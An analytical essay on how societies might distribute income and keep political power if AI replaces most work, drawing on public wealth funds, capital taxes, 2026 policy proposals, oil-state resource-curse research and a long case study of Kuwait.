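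Economists were arguing for wider ownership long before modern AI. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked what would happen if automation greatly reduced labor's share of income. He imagined a few very rich owners and a mass of poor people who worked as their butlers and maids. A welfare state could prevent this, but Meade worried that high income taxes would discourage work, saving and risk-taking. He wanted ordinary people to own a much larger share of property. He argued that property gives its owners security and independence, including independence from the government.

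Later plans differ mainly in who holds the assets. Meade came to favor a state that owned about half of the nation's wealth and collected the income without managing the companies. In 1994 the American economist John Roemer proposed giving citizens coupons that they could invest in mutual funds but not sell for cash. A 2025 plan by Garman would make large companies transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Alaska already has a similar but more modest scheme, a state fund that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

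In theory, a fund that owns 40% of the country's capital and pays out all its income gives each person the same $36,000 as a 40% tax. Growiec and colleagues still suspect that the fund would work better. Under a tax, the owners keep the capital and have an incentive to hide its income or move it abroad. Under basic capital, citizens own part of the capital directly, and their income rises with everyone else's. Korinek and Lockwood also see ownership as a form of insurance. If people receive AI shares before anyone knows how valuable AI will become, they gain automatically if its value turns out to be high, and the government has less need for high capital taxes later.

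But a fund's share of the economy's capital can shrink. Suppose capital returns 10% a year, the fund pays out everything it earns and private owners reinvest half their income. After fourteen years the private owners' holdings have nearly doubled, and the fund's share of all capital has fallen from 40% to 25%. The fund could keep its share by reinvesting half its income too, but the payment would then start at $18,000. A tax does not have this problem, because it takes 40% of whatever capital earns each year.

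### Objections to a public stake

People might sell their shares. At a 4% return, an asset that pays $36,000 a year is worth $900,000, and anyone with debts would be tempted to sell it. The buyers would mostly be people who were already rich, so ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that citizens must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings.

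A rule that stops people from selling their shares, borrowing against them or taking them abroad weakens Meade's argument, because it leaves them little of the independence he valued in property. A share then resembles a pension, since its value depends on the government's willingness to keep paying. It would still differ from a pension if citizens could vote on how companies were run, but that raises the question of who should control the companies.

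A fund that held 40% of the votes in the largest companies could make the government their dominant shareholder as well as their regulator. If the fund had no votes, the people who run the machines now would keep control of them. Meade accepted that compromise in his later plan because he thought the state needed only the income.

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Ethan Zuckerman raises a related worry, that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government to take a stake in them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned part of a company would lose money by restraining it or letting it fail.

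Capital flight threatens both taxes and funds. If an investment earns 10% and one country taxes the return at 40% while its neighbor charges 10%, the owner keeps 6% in the first country and 9% in the second. Data centers are hard to move once built, but companies can build the next one elsewhere or book their profits in a tax haven. Garman proposes basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that leaving would not reduce what it owes unless it also gave up its customers there.

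Both policies could also slow investment. In the model, growth depends on building more equipment, and rich owners reinvest much of their income, while people who receive payments might spend most of theirs. A one-time transfer of shares harms later investment less than a yearly tax does, but only if investors believe it will not happen again. Growiec and colleagues accept that basic capital could change how much a society saves but do not estimate by how much.

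### Proposals in 2026

The heads of several AI companies now support some form of payment or ownership. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Americans owe capital gains tax only when they sell an asset, so owners whose shares kept rising could put it off for decades.

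Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes more ambitious measures as unemployment worsens. In its milder "10% scenario", the priority is expanding unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries and for basic needs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the options would include basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity, though Anthropic is less certain about what would be right at that point.

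Elon Musk goes furthest, promising "universal high income". He thinks work will be optional within 20 years, perhaps within 10, poverty will disappear and people will not need to save. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes the plan as government-funded. Abundant production would make a generous payment easier to afford, but it would not determine who received the payment, and anyone who took Musk's advice and saved nothing would depend entirely on the government.

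Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May that he no longer believes fixed cash payments alone are enough. He prefers a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing capacity to use, sell or give away. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI laboratories and companies that use their technology, and could pay its returns directly to citizens.

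By July, Altman had offered the government 5% of OpenAI's shares and suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to a Financial Times story summarized by Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and reports that the fund would rely on donated shares instead of taxpayers' money. President Trump confirmed that he had discussed ways to make the public a partner in AI companies. Congress would probably have to approve any deal, and Stan (2026) found in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for one existed.

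Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger version in June. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on "systemically important" AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a sovereign wealth fund. It covers data centers and robotics as well as software, which fits the prediction that equipment will earn most of the income. Companies such as Google, for which AI is only part of the business, could avoid the tax on their other businesses by splitting them off.

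These funds would pay very little at today's prices. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. A 4% return on that is $5 a year. Sanders's fund would hold $7 trillion, or about $20,600 a person, and pay roughly $820 a year at the same return. Both funds would become far more valuable if AI companies earned a large part of national income, which is the case they are meant for. But 5% of the AI companies would always be a much smaller stake than the 40% of all capital that pays $36,000 in the example.

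*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by economists at Google DeepMind, judges eleven such policies by whether they give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, hold up across different economic scenarios and can be carried out in practice. The agency criterion matters because a payment can keep people comfortable while leaving them without influence.

A separate DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, rates 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no labor. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a person's earnings rise. Suppose the government guarantees $20,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings receives $20,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $15,000, and the payment ends at $40,000. As wages disappear, more people qualify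 automatically, and the scheme gradually becomes something close to a basic income. Its cost therefore rises as revenue from wage taxes falls, so it still needs revenue from capital. The ratings come from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, so they are judgments rather than measurements of the policies' effects.

Bruenig thinks none of this requires new ideas. Countries already know how to support people who do not work, through child allowances, pensions, health care and unemployment benefits, and how to limit private fortunes, through taxes and public ownership. But most of these programs would need a new source of money, and voters may also resist. Bruenig cites a poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% favored direct income support.

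### Countries that own little AI

A tax on capital raises little in a country whose citizens own little capital. In the example, if the state can tax only a tenth of the capital, the payment is $3,600. Growiec and colleagues find that foreign ownership can even make such a country look more equal, because income that would have gone to its richest people goes abroad. However, the country as a whole becomes poorer.

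Many countries start from a weak position. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI supply chains depend on insecure data work in the Global South, while a few companies in the Global North capture the value. In slides published by the Bank of England in 2026, Korinek called the distribution problem "most severe for global income distribution".

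A country that hosts foreign data centers can tax them, but companies may then build the next ones elsewhere. A country that hosts none can tax its consumers, or charge AI companies according to their local sales, as in Garman's plan. Either approach works only while its people have money to spend, and they may have little if machines abroad do the work they used to be paid for.

Trammell and Patel argue that once automation is widespread, taxing capital may be the only way to reduce inequality, and that it would often require international cooperation. If every country taxed capital at the same rate, owners could not avoid the tax by moving their capital abroad. This would not by itself help poorer countries, because each government would still keep the revenue from its own capital.

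Suppose two countries have equal populations, and capital earns $200,000 a year per person in one and $10,000 in the other. Both tax that income at 40%. If each country shares only its own revenue among its people, each person receives $80,000 a year in the first and $4,000 in the second. If the countries pool the revenue, everyone receives $42,000. Voters in the richer country would each have to give up $38,000 a year to people whose labor they no longer needed.

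## Political theories of a state that does not need its people's work

Public funds and taxes on capital can support people without wages only as long as governments keep paying. So far governments have had a practical reason to do so, because they depend on workers who can strike, taxpayers who can demand something in return for their money, officials who can refuse to cooperate, and soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced the workers, officials and soldiers, people could still vote and protest, but a government would lose much less by ignoring them.

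Political scientists worked out much of this argument by studying countries that live on oil.

### States that live on rent

A rent is income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from producing more. The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi refined the definition in *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In his version, foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help generate it while the majority distribute or spend it.

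In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross collected the reasons why oil income might favor authoritarian rule. He explains that many historians think representative government in England and France grew out of rulers' attempts to raise taxes. A government with enough oil can leave its people untaxed, which gives them less reason to demand a say. It can also buy off opponents, pay for a larger security force, and crowd out the businesses and associations that might organize against it.

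Some case studies fit this account. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil, and Jordan's government faced stronger demands for representation when foreign aid and money from Jordanians abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, found little evidence that taxation had ever produced such demands in the region. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, he argued, but not pressure for democracy.

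Governments with similar resource rents can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later received resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on public services when they fear a revolt.

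### Why elites extended the vote

Most Western societies extended voting rights during the nineteenth century, and unprecedented redistribution followed. The influential paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that fear of revolution also led elites to extend the vote.

Elites could have handed out money instead of extending the vote, but the poor would not have believed a promise of future payments. Suppose the poor can stage a successful revolt in only one year out of ten, and that a revolt would be worth $300 a year to each of them from then on. The elite can offer each of them $1,000 in the dangerous year but will have no reason to pay in the other nine, so the offer averages only $100 a year and the poor would do better to revolt. If they had the vote, they could set taxes and payments themselves every year, and if that brought each of them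 $500 a year, they would have no reason to revolt.

Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany came just before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The timing fits the theory that fear of revolution can drive reform, but democratic ideas were also spreading across Europe then and may have influenced some reformers more.

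The theory implies that a democracy that automates its economy already has a commitment in place, because the right to vote is hard to take back. It also implies that a government whose people have no real vote would have no reason to grant one if it could put down any revolt with machines.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

If governments become less responsive when they do not need taxpayers, countries that depend on oil should be less democratic. Ross tested this with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 for the most authoritarian to 10 for the most democratic, and measured oil dependence as exports of oil, gas and coal relative to the size of the economy. He then estimated how oil dependence related to the democracy score five years later, allowing for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership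 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Ross estimated that oil dependence at the 1995 level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale by about 1.5 points. Equal dependence on other minerals lowered it by 2.1 points, while exports of food and farm products had no harmful effect. This fits rentier theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments little rent. He also estimated that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people would lower the score by 0.93 points if income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

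His evidence for the role of taxes is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he looked two or three years ahead. Most of the effect of oil must therefore have come through something else, or through aspects of taxation that his measure missed.

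Comparisons between countries can also mislead because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much besides oil. Saudi Arabia might be authoritarian even without it. Researchers can control for permanent differences by comparing each country only with its own past, a method called country fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he did this.

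Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on change over time, using data from as early as 1800. Democracy declined as resource income rose in only eight of the 53 countries they followed, all of which relied on oil or other minerals. The two rose together in 19 countries, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. They found no resource curse in their statistical model of 163 countries either, which also used fixed effects. In that model, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

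Using the same data, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that a country's own past is a poor baseline when the whole world is changing. Many oil producers became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

They also objected that Haber and Menaldo treated two centuries as one period. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the industry outside the West and kept most of the rents. Governments then nationalized it, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil harmed democracy after that date, even with fixed effects. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate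 of oil producers.

The effect was modest. With the break at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. With the break at 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Every break tested from 1982 to 1990 gave a significant harmful effect, but the size of the effect depended on the year chosen.

If oil money makes governments less accountable, losing it should make them more accountable. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about nine percentage points above the trend, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue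 fell, and protests for democracy became more common. These findings fit rentier theory, although an economic slump could also have weakened these governments and brought people onto the streets. Even after the peak, the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

Researchers still disagree about how oil wealth affects politics. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, thought the field was perhaps further from a consensus than it had been a decade or more earlier. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find large differences between regions and substantial evidence that no political curse exists. Others whom Brooks and Kurtz cite think that oil stabilizes whatever kind of government a country already has. That would explain why many studies find little movement toward democracy in oil-rich autocracies. It would also make it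 important for a country to secure its democracy before the oil money arrives.

### Institutions before the money

When Norway discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and already had little corruption, reliable courts and a critical press. The state invested its oil income in a fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. A budget rule limits yearly withdrawals to the fund's expected return of about 3%, or roughly $9,000 per person. The money helps to fund public services and is not paid out as cash.

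The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised Norway's finance ministry, finds it hard to judge how far other countries could copy this, because few of them start with such institutions. Norway is also less of a rentier state than the size of its fund implies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue, so the state still relies heavily on the rest of the economy and its workers. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a huge rent for everyone's benefit while it still needs their work, but we can't infer from it what would happen if that need disappeared.

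Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, became rich in oil with much weaker institutions. ExxonMobil announced a large discovery there in 2015, and oil now supplies more than 37% of government revenue. After losing the 2020 election, the ruling party refused for five months to give up power. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, chose Guyana as a country where the resource curse ought to appear, but concluded from documents, data and 11 interviews that oil had not caused the trouble. They blame winner-take-all elections, parties divided along ethnic lines and politicians with little commitment to democracy. The 2020 crisis came before most of the oil money, which supports their account, but the boom is only a few years old and any political effects of oil may take longer to appear.

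### From oil to AI

The term "intelligence curse" applies the idea of a resource curse to labor-replacing AI. Its proponents argue that governments invest in schools, roads and reliable courts because these make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, and that companies offer good pay to attract the workers they need. If AI did the work instead, a government could collect its revenue from a few AI companies and would get no financial return from educating anyone.

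A change in the makeup of tax revenue would be an early sign that a state is becoming less dependent on its people's work. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the United States, most tax revenue now comes from taxing wages, so the government still has a strong financial interest in people having jobs.

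People who warn of an intelligence curse expect it to be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out eventually, which gives a government a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run their ministries and armies, whereas AI and robots could do that work. A government with cheap drones and constant surveillance would have little to fear from the kind of revolt that, according to Eibl and Hertog, pushed some rulers to build welfare states.

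But governments pay for schools and hospitals partly because voters demand them, not just for the financial return. Proponents accept that good institutions can break the curse, as they did in Norway, and think this probably requires democracy. It is less clear whether democracy would survive the change.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that democracy might survive only in form in a state that does not need its people's work. People influence large institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need their labor. An official can apply a harsh rule leniently, and a government cannot antagonize the population too much when its police officers and soldiers come from that population. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without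 it.

People could lose their influence without anyone planning it. A country that insisted on human commanders and officials might fall behind one that used faster machines, and a company that insisted on human workers might lose customers in the same way. Losing influence in one area would also weaken it in others. For example, companies that grew rich from AI could spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, making it easier to replace still more people.

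In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, life could look comfortable, with less crime and better public services. People would still vote, but their votes would have little effect on what the government did. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems would outbid humans for land and energy, and governments would have no reason to protect humans. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

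Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this picture makes society too passive. In such scenarios, every feedback loop makes the loss of influence worse and nobody organizes effectively against it, although conflict has shaped how people adopted earlier technologies. Jedlička also argues that people act on their expectations. For example, customers who think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of what AI will do could therefore set off a major political conflict before AI can do it.

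This is a serious objection for the years when people still staff the army and most of the economy. It is weaker for a later stage, when people would have lost the leverage they need to resist. If both accounts are right, people have their best chance of securing their position while others still need their work.

### How AI income differs from oil income

AI income in a country like the United States would not fit Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, because much of it would come from customers at home and private companies would receive it before the government did. The government would have to tax those companies, which would give them the bargaining power that working taxpayers have now.

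Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hinder democracy once governments took control of the profits. A capital tax or a public fund large enough to support everyone would put a government in a similar position, so policies meant to distribute income could also weaken democracy. Leaving the profits with the companies would instead make people without assets dependent on the owners.

This strengthens James Meade's case for letting citizens own property, since people with their own income from capital need less from either side. But their ownership would still depend on the law, which a government that no longer needed their cooperation could change.

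### Power without work

Retired people already have political influence without working. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24, and politicians are reluctant to cut pensions. A state can evidently keep paying people whose work it does not need.

The experience of retirees is good evidence that voters will support people who have stopped working, but much weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody works. Retirees are a minority, and younger workers pay for their pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves. The judges who would hear a pensioner's complaint and the officials who count pensioners' votes also have jobs.

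Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, expects people to do very well in such a society. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages may fall below subsistence, but they think most people will live from investments, property and government payments. They expect humanity to resemble the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Qatari citizens receive a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, Social Security could pay everyone aged 18 or older more than $150,000 a year.

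Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the wealth mainly because governments have done so increasingly for a century. In developed countries, public social spending rose from less than 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. They conclude that the rich have less political power than many believe, because the rich would presumably have stopped this increase if they could.

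The trend is real, but governments needed workers and soldiers throughout that century. The cause could be growing wealth, which AI would increase, or ordinary people's leverage over governments, which AI would reduce, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Qatar is a good precedent for living comfortably without much work but a poor one for political power, because its citizens cannot vote out the ruling family. The migrants who do most of the work have even less influence, because the state can send them home. Being needed is evidently not enough to give people power if they lack rights. This is also a reason to think that rights might protect people who are no longer needed.

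### Whether voters would pay people who could work

A democracy can keep supporting people without jobs only if most voters think it fair. Many believe in reciprocity, the idea that people who share in what a society produces should contribute if they can. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people who surfed all day off Malibu had no claim to public funds. Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher who defends basic income, replied in 1991 that jobs are scarce and that people who hold them owe something to those who do not.

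Van Parijs's reply becomes more persuasive as jobs disappear. It is hard to blame people for not working when nobody will hire them, and if machines produce the income, workers don't have to give up part of their wages to support them. The conflict is likely to be sharpest when only some jobs have gone, and perhaps 60 percent of people still work and must help pay for the other 40 percent.

Voters have so far been skeptical of basic income. In June 2016, about 77% of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment to introduce an unconditional basic income, which its supporters suggested setting at 2,500 francs a month for adults. In October 2025, about 63% of voters in Hamburg rejected even a trial. Voters in such referendums are also judging the cost and design of a particular plan, so the results are weaker evidence of their views on the principle than the margins suggest.

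Opinion polls are more mixed. In the European Social Survey of 2016, support for a basic income ranged from about a third of respondents in Norway to about 80% in Lithuania. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 45% of Americans favored a government payment of $1,000 a month to every adult and 54% opposed it, though about two-thirds of those under 30 were in favor. In the poll that Bruenig cites, Americans preferred government jobs to payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

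Most of these people answered when jobs were available, so they probably pictured recipients who had chosen not to work. The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that Europeans consider the elderly the most deserving of public support, followed by sick and disabled people, with the unemployed further down. People tend to be more generous to those who are not responsible for their situation or who have already contributed. Someone who lost a job to AI after twenty years of work might therefore get more sympathy than today's unemployed, but a young person who had never found a job could not point to past contributions. South Africa, where mass unemployment has lasted for decades, pays grants to millions of adults without jobs, so persistent joblessness does not always turn a democracy against such payments.

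## Countries that live on resource income: Kuwait and Nauru

Kuwait comes closest to being a country whose citizens can all live well without depending on their own work. It is a small, oil-rich emirate at the head of the Persian Gulf, with about 1.5 million citizens and several million foreign residents who do most of the work. Its citizens have lived on oil income for three generations, since the late 1940s. Nauru, a Pacific island, grew rich on phosphate and then lost that income.

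In *Kuwait* (2026), an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs, Bryn Barnard asks whether the country could be a model for a world without work. Barnard, an artist, taught mostly Kuwaiti pupils at an international high school for five years. He quotes the policy analyst Selma Khalil, who wrote that Kuwait "resembles an automated society which runs on UBI", or universal basic income. The essay is one teacher's testimony, and it describes a working democracy that Kuwait no longer has. Official statistics support parts of his account and contradict others.

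### How the oil money reaches citizens

The state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation sells the oil and the government receives the proceeds, which makes Kuwait a textbook rentier state. It collects no income tax from its people. Citizens get free schooling and health care, housing grants, and cheap food, fuel and electricity. Barnard writes that in times of unrest the emir, Kuwait's hereditary ruler, has also forgiven everyone's debts or provided a year of free groceries.

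Kuwaitis receive most of the money as pay. Article 41 of the 1962 constitution gives every Kuwaiti the right to work and obliges the state to try to make work available on fair terms. Governments have long acted as if the article guaranteed everyone a government job, though it does not, and they rarely dismiss anyone. Many of these jobs demand little or no work.

The economist Ziad Daoud, in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, describes public-sector jobs as a way for governments across the region to share out rents and buy political loyalty. In Iraq, which has much less oil per person than Kuwait, the government employs about 40% of the workforce and pays twice as much as private employers do.

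A salary has a political advantage over a cash payment because it looks earned. Voters elsewhere also seem to care about this, judging by the poll in which Americans preferred government jobs to payments.

The arrangement is expensive. The finance ministry's accounts for the year to March 2026, summarized in Kuwait News' *المالية* (2026), give these totals:

| Kuwait's budget, April 2025 to March 2026 | Billion dinars | Billion dollars |
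|---|---|---|
| Oil revenue | 13.6 | 43.9 |
| Other revenue | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Salaries | about 15.0 | about 48.4 |
| Subsidies | 4.2 | 13.5 |
| All other spending | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| Deficit | 7.1 | 23 |

Salaries alone cost the government more than it earned from oil. Salaries and subsidies together came to about $41,000 per citizen, including children. Some of this money goes to foreigners who work for the government, and Kuwaiti teachers, police officers and engineers do real work for their share. But the $41,000 is still more than the $36,000 per person that a 40% tax on capital would pay in the earlier example of a largely automated economy.

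Kuwait would have needed 52% more oil revenue to balance that budget. Before the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the finance ministry estimated that it needed an oil price of about $90 a barrel, when oil was selling for around $70. Kuwait's dependence on oil is growing. Daoud cites International Monetary Fund estimates of the oil price at which a country's exports pay for its imports and for the money foreign workers send home. For the Gulf states as a group, that price rose from $47 to $64 a barrel between 2016 and 2024, and Kuwait's rose too.

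### Who does the work

Barnard writes that three migrants work for every Kuwaiti. A photo caption in The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) gives about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, or two foreigners per citizen. Among workers, foreigners outnumber Kuwaitis by about six to one. Kuwait had 3.044 million workers at the end of June 2026, of whom 431,385 were Kuwaiti, according to إبراهيم's *3 044 ملايين شخص في سوق العمل الكويتي بنهاية يونيو 2026* (2026). Indian workers alone outnumbered Kuwaiti workers by two to one.

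Most Kuwaitis are not civil servants, although they are often described as a nation of idle ones. Al-Anba's *901 8 ألف مواطن ومقيم خارج قوة العمل* (2026) reports that about 523,000 citizens are outside the labor force, more than have jobs. Around 186,000 of them are retired and have an income, and many of the others are studying or running a household. Three-quarters of Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government, according to end-of-2025 figures reported in الحطاب's *441.2 ألف موظف كويتي... ثلاثة أرباعهم في القطاع الحكومي* (2026).

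Most Kuwaiti citizens old enough to work already do no paid work. Leaving aside the unemployed, about 34 of every 100 have a government job, 11 have a private one and 55 have none. Their employment rate of about 45% is close to the lowest rate that economists considered plausible for the United States in 2050 if AI advances rapidly.

Some government jobs in Kuwait do involve real work. Kuwaitis make up 93.58% of the workforce in the oil sector, according to Arab Times' *Kuwaitization in oil sector witnesses significant leap* (2026), so citizens run the industry that funds the other government jobs. That is a reassuring precedent for a society that lives on what machines produce and needs some people who understand them. Official statistics do not separate sinecures from other government posts, and estimates of how many Kuwaitis are paid to do nothing are mostly anecdotal.

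### Daily life

Absenteeism is chronic in the government offices that Barnard describes, and one investigation found an employee who had collected a salary for more than a decade without coming to work. This is evidence about Jahoda's latent functions of work, because a sinecure offers an office, colleagues and a title. If those were worth much on their own, fewer people would stay away.

Kuwaitis can find company outside work. Men meet every week at a *diwaniya*, a gathering in a private house where they eat, smoke, arrange marriages and argue about politics, and women have an equivalent. In Barnard's account, Kuwaitis spend the rest of their free time mostly on shopping, restaurants, desert farms, beach houses and fast cars. He also describes people who used their security to do something difficult. Kuwait's television industry is famous across the Arab world, and the sculptor Sami Mohamed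 and the painter Shurooq Amin have reputations abroad. The state supports artists but also restricts what they can show in Kuwait, and officials have repeatedly shut down Amin's exhibitions there.

Kuwait came 30th in the 2025 World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives. The United Arab Emirates was 21st and Saudi Arabia 32nd. Citizens who don't need to work much are therefore probably not miserable. The ranking is not conclusive, though, because people in rich countries generally rate their lives highly whether or not they work, and the averages for Gulf countries mix citizens with foreign residents.

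Foreigners have a much worse opinion of Kuwait. InterNations, a network for people living abroad, ranked it last of 53 countries for quality of life, friendliness and work culture. Its members are mostly professionals, and maids and construction workers might have rated Kuwait even lower.

### What children learn when a job is waiting

Kuwait is one of the few places with evidence on the test of succession, and the results are poor. In 2019, Kuwaiti fourth graders averaged 383 in mathematics on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. That is more than a standard deviation below the reference score of 500, despite high spending on schools.

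Barnard gives a teacher's view of the reasons. Some of his pupils could not tie their shoes or pack their schoolbags because maids had always done it for them. Foreign teachers earned extra money by doing Kuwaiti children's homework, and migrants in Kuwait City workshops built the models that pupils were supposed to make themselves. In 2023 the government disciplined four education ministry employees for selling exam questions and answers to at least 400 students. Each year, hundreds of students on state scholarships return from foreign universities after a year or less because they cannot do the work.

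A pupil who expects a government post whatever their grades has less reason to study, and this part of the explanation is relevant to a society without paid work. But the families Barnard taught could afford servants, who would do children's chores in any rich household. Bahrain also employs many citizens in government and relies heavily on foreign workers, yet its fourth graders averaged 480 on the same mathematics test. Living on oil income evidently does not automatically lead to low scores, although several rounds of reform have failed to raise Kuwait's.

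Barnard gives the example of Fahed Al-Habib, who studied film in San Francisco on a Kuwaiti scholarship, gave up government support and worked his way up in Hollywood from editorial assistant to visual effects producer at Marvel. Al-Habib advised one of Barnard's students to leave Kuwait. Barnard observes that nobody would have that option if the whole world were without work. This limits Kuwait's value as a precedent, because ambitious Kuwaitis can still go where people compete for demanding jobs.

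### Health

Kuwaitis have one of the world's highest rates of obesity, and Barnard reports that the country ranks third for type 2 diabetes. He asks whether people without work are bound to be "fat, happy, incompetent, sick and short-lived". Life expectancy in Kuwait is about 80 years, so "short-lived" does not fit. That figure is somewhat inflated, however, because many foreign workers are young and healthy when they arrive and go home when they fall ill.

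It is hard to blame undemanding jobs for the diabetes, which Barnard himself links to the amount of American fast food that Kuwaitis eat. He blames marriage between first cousins for a range of hereditary illnesses. Fast food and cousin marriage are also common in Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, which have similar health problems.

### Migrants in the place of machines

Barnard compares Kuwait's migrants to robots. The comparison fits the experience of citizens, who rely on other people's labor for meals, clean streets and their children's lessons. It fails for the economy as a whole, because migrants earn wages and spend them or send them home. Kuwait has six foreign workers for every Kuwaiti one, so it can show what happens to people when others do most of the work, but not whether a society can produce what it needs with little human work.

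Migrants also have no power over the terms of their work. A foreign worker's right to live in Kuwait usually depends on an employer who acts as sponsor, and the state can end it. About 400,000 Palestinians eventually settled in Kuwait after 1948 and did much to build the modern country. Some supported Iraq when it invaded in 1990. After the war, Kuwait forced out nearly all those who remained and hired people from Asia and other Arab countries instead. Governments also shift costs to foreigners when they can. Daoud cites a Kuwaiti plan to raise fuel prices for foreign residents only.

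Replacing migrants with machines would remove that injustice, and it would make production cheaper if the machines cost less than the migrants' wages. But Kuwait also depends on income from abroad, since people in other countries buy its oil with money they mostly earned by working. The whole world cannot live on income from abroad, so a world without paid work would have to live on what its own machines produced. The countries most like Kuwait would be those that sold AI services to everyone else.

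### Losing a parliament

For most of the period since 1963, Kuwait had an elected National Assembly that could question ministers and block laws, which made it the freest of the Gulf monarchies. Barnard describes its elections as frequent and hard fought. Emir Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah dissolved the assembly in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. In September 2026, Kuwait's highest court of appeal sentenced many of the assembly's former members to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

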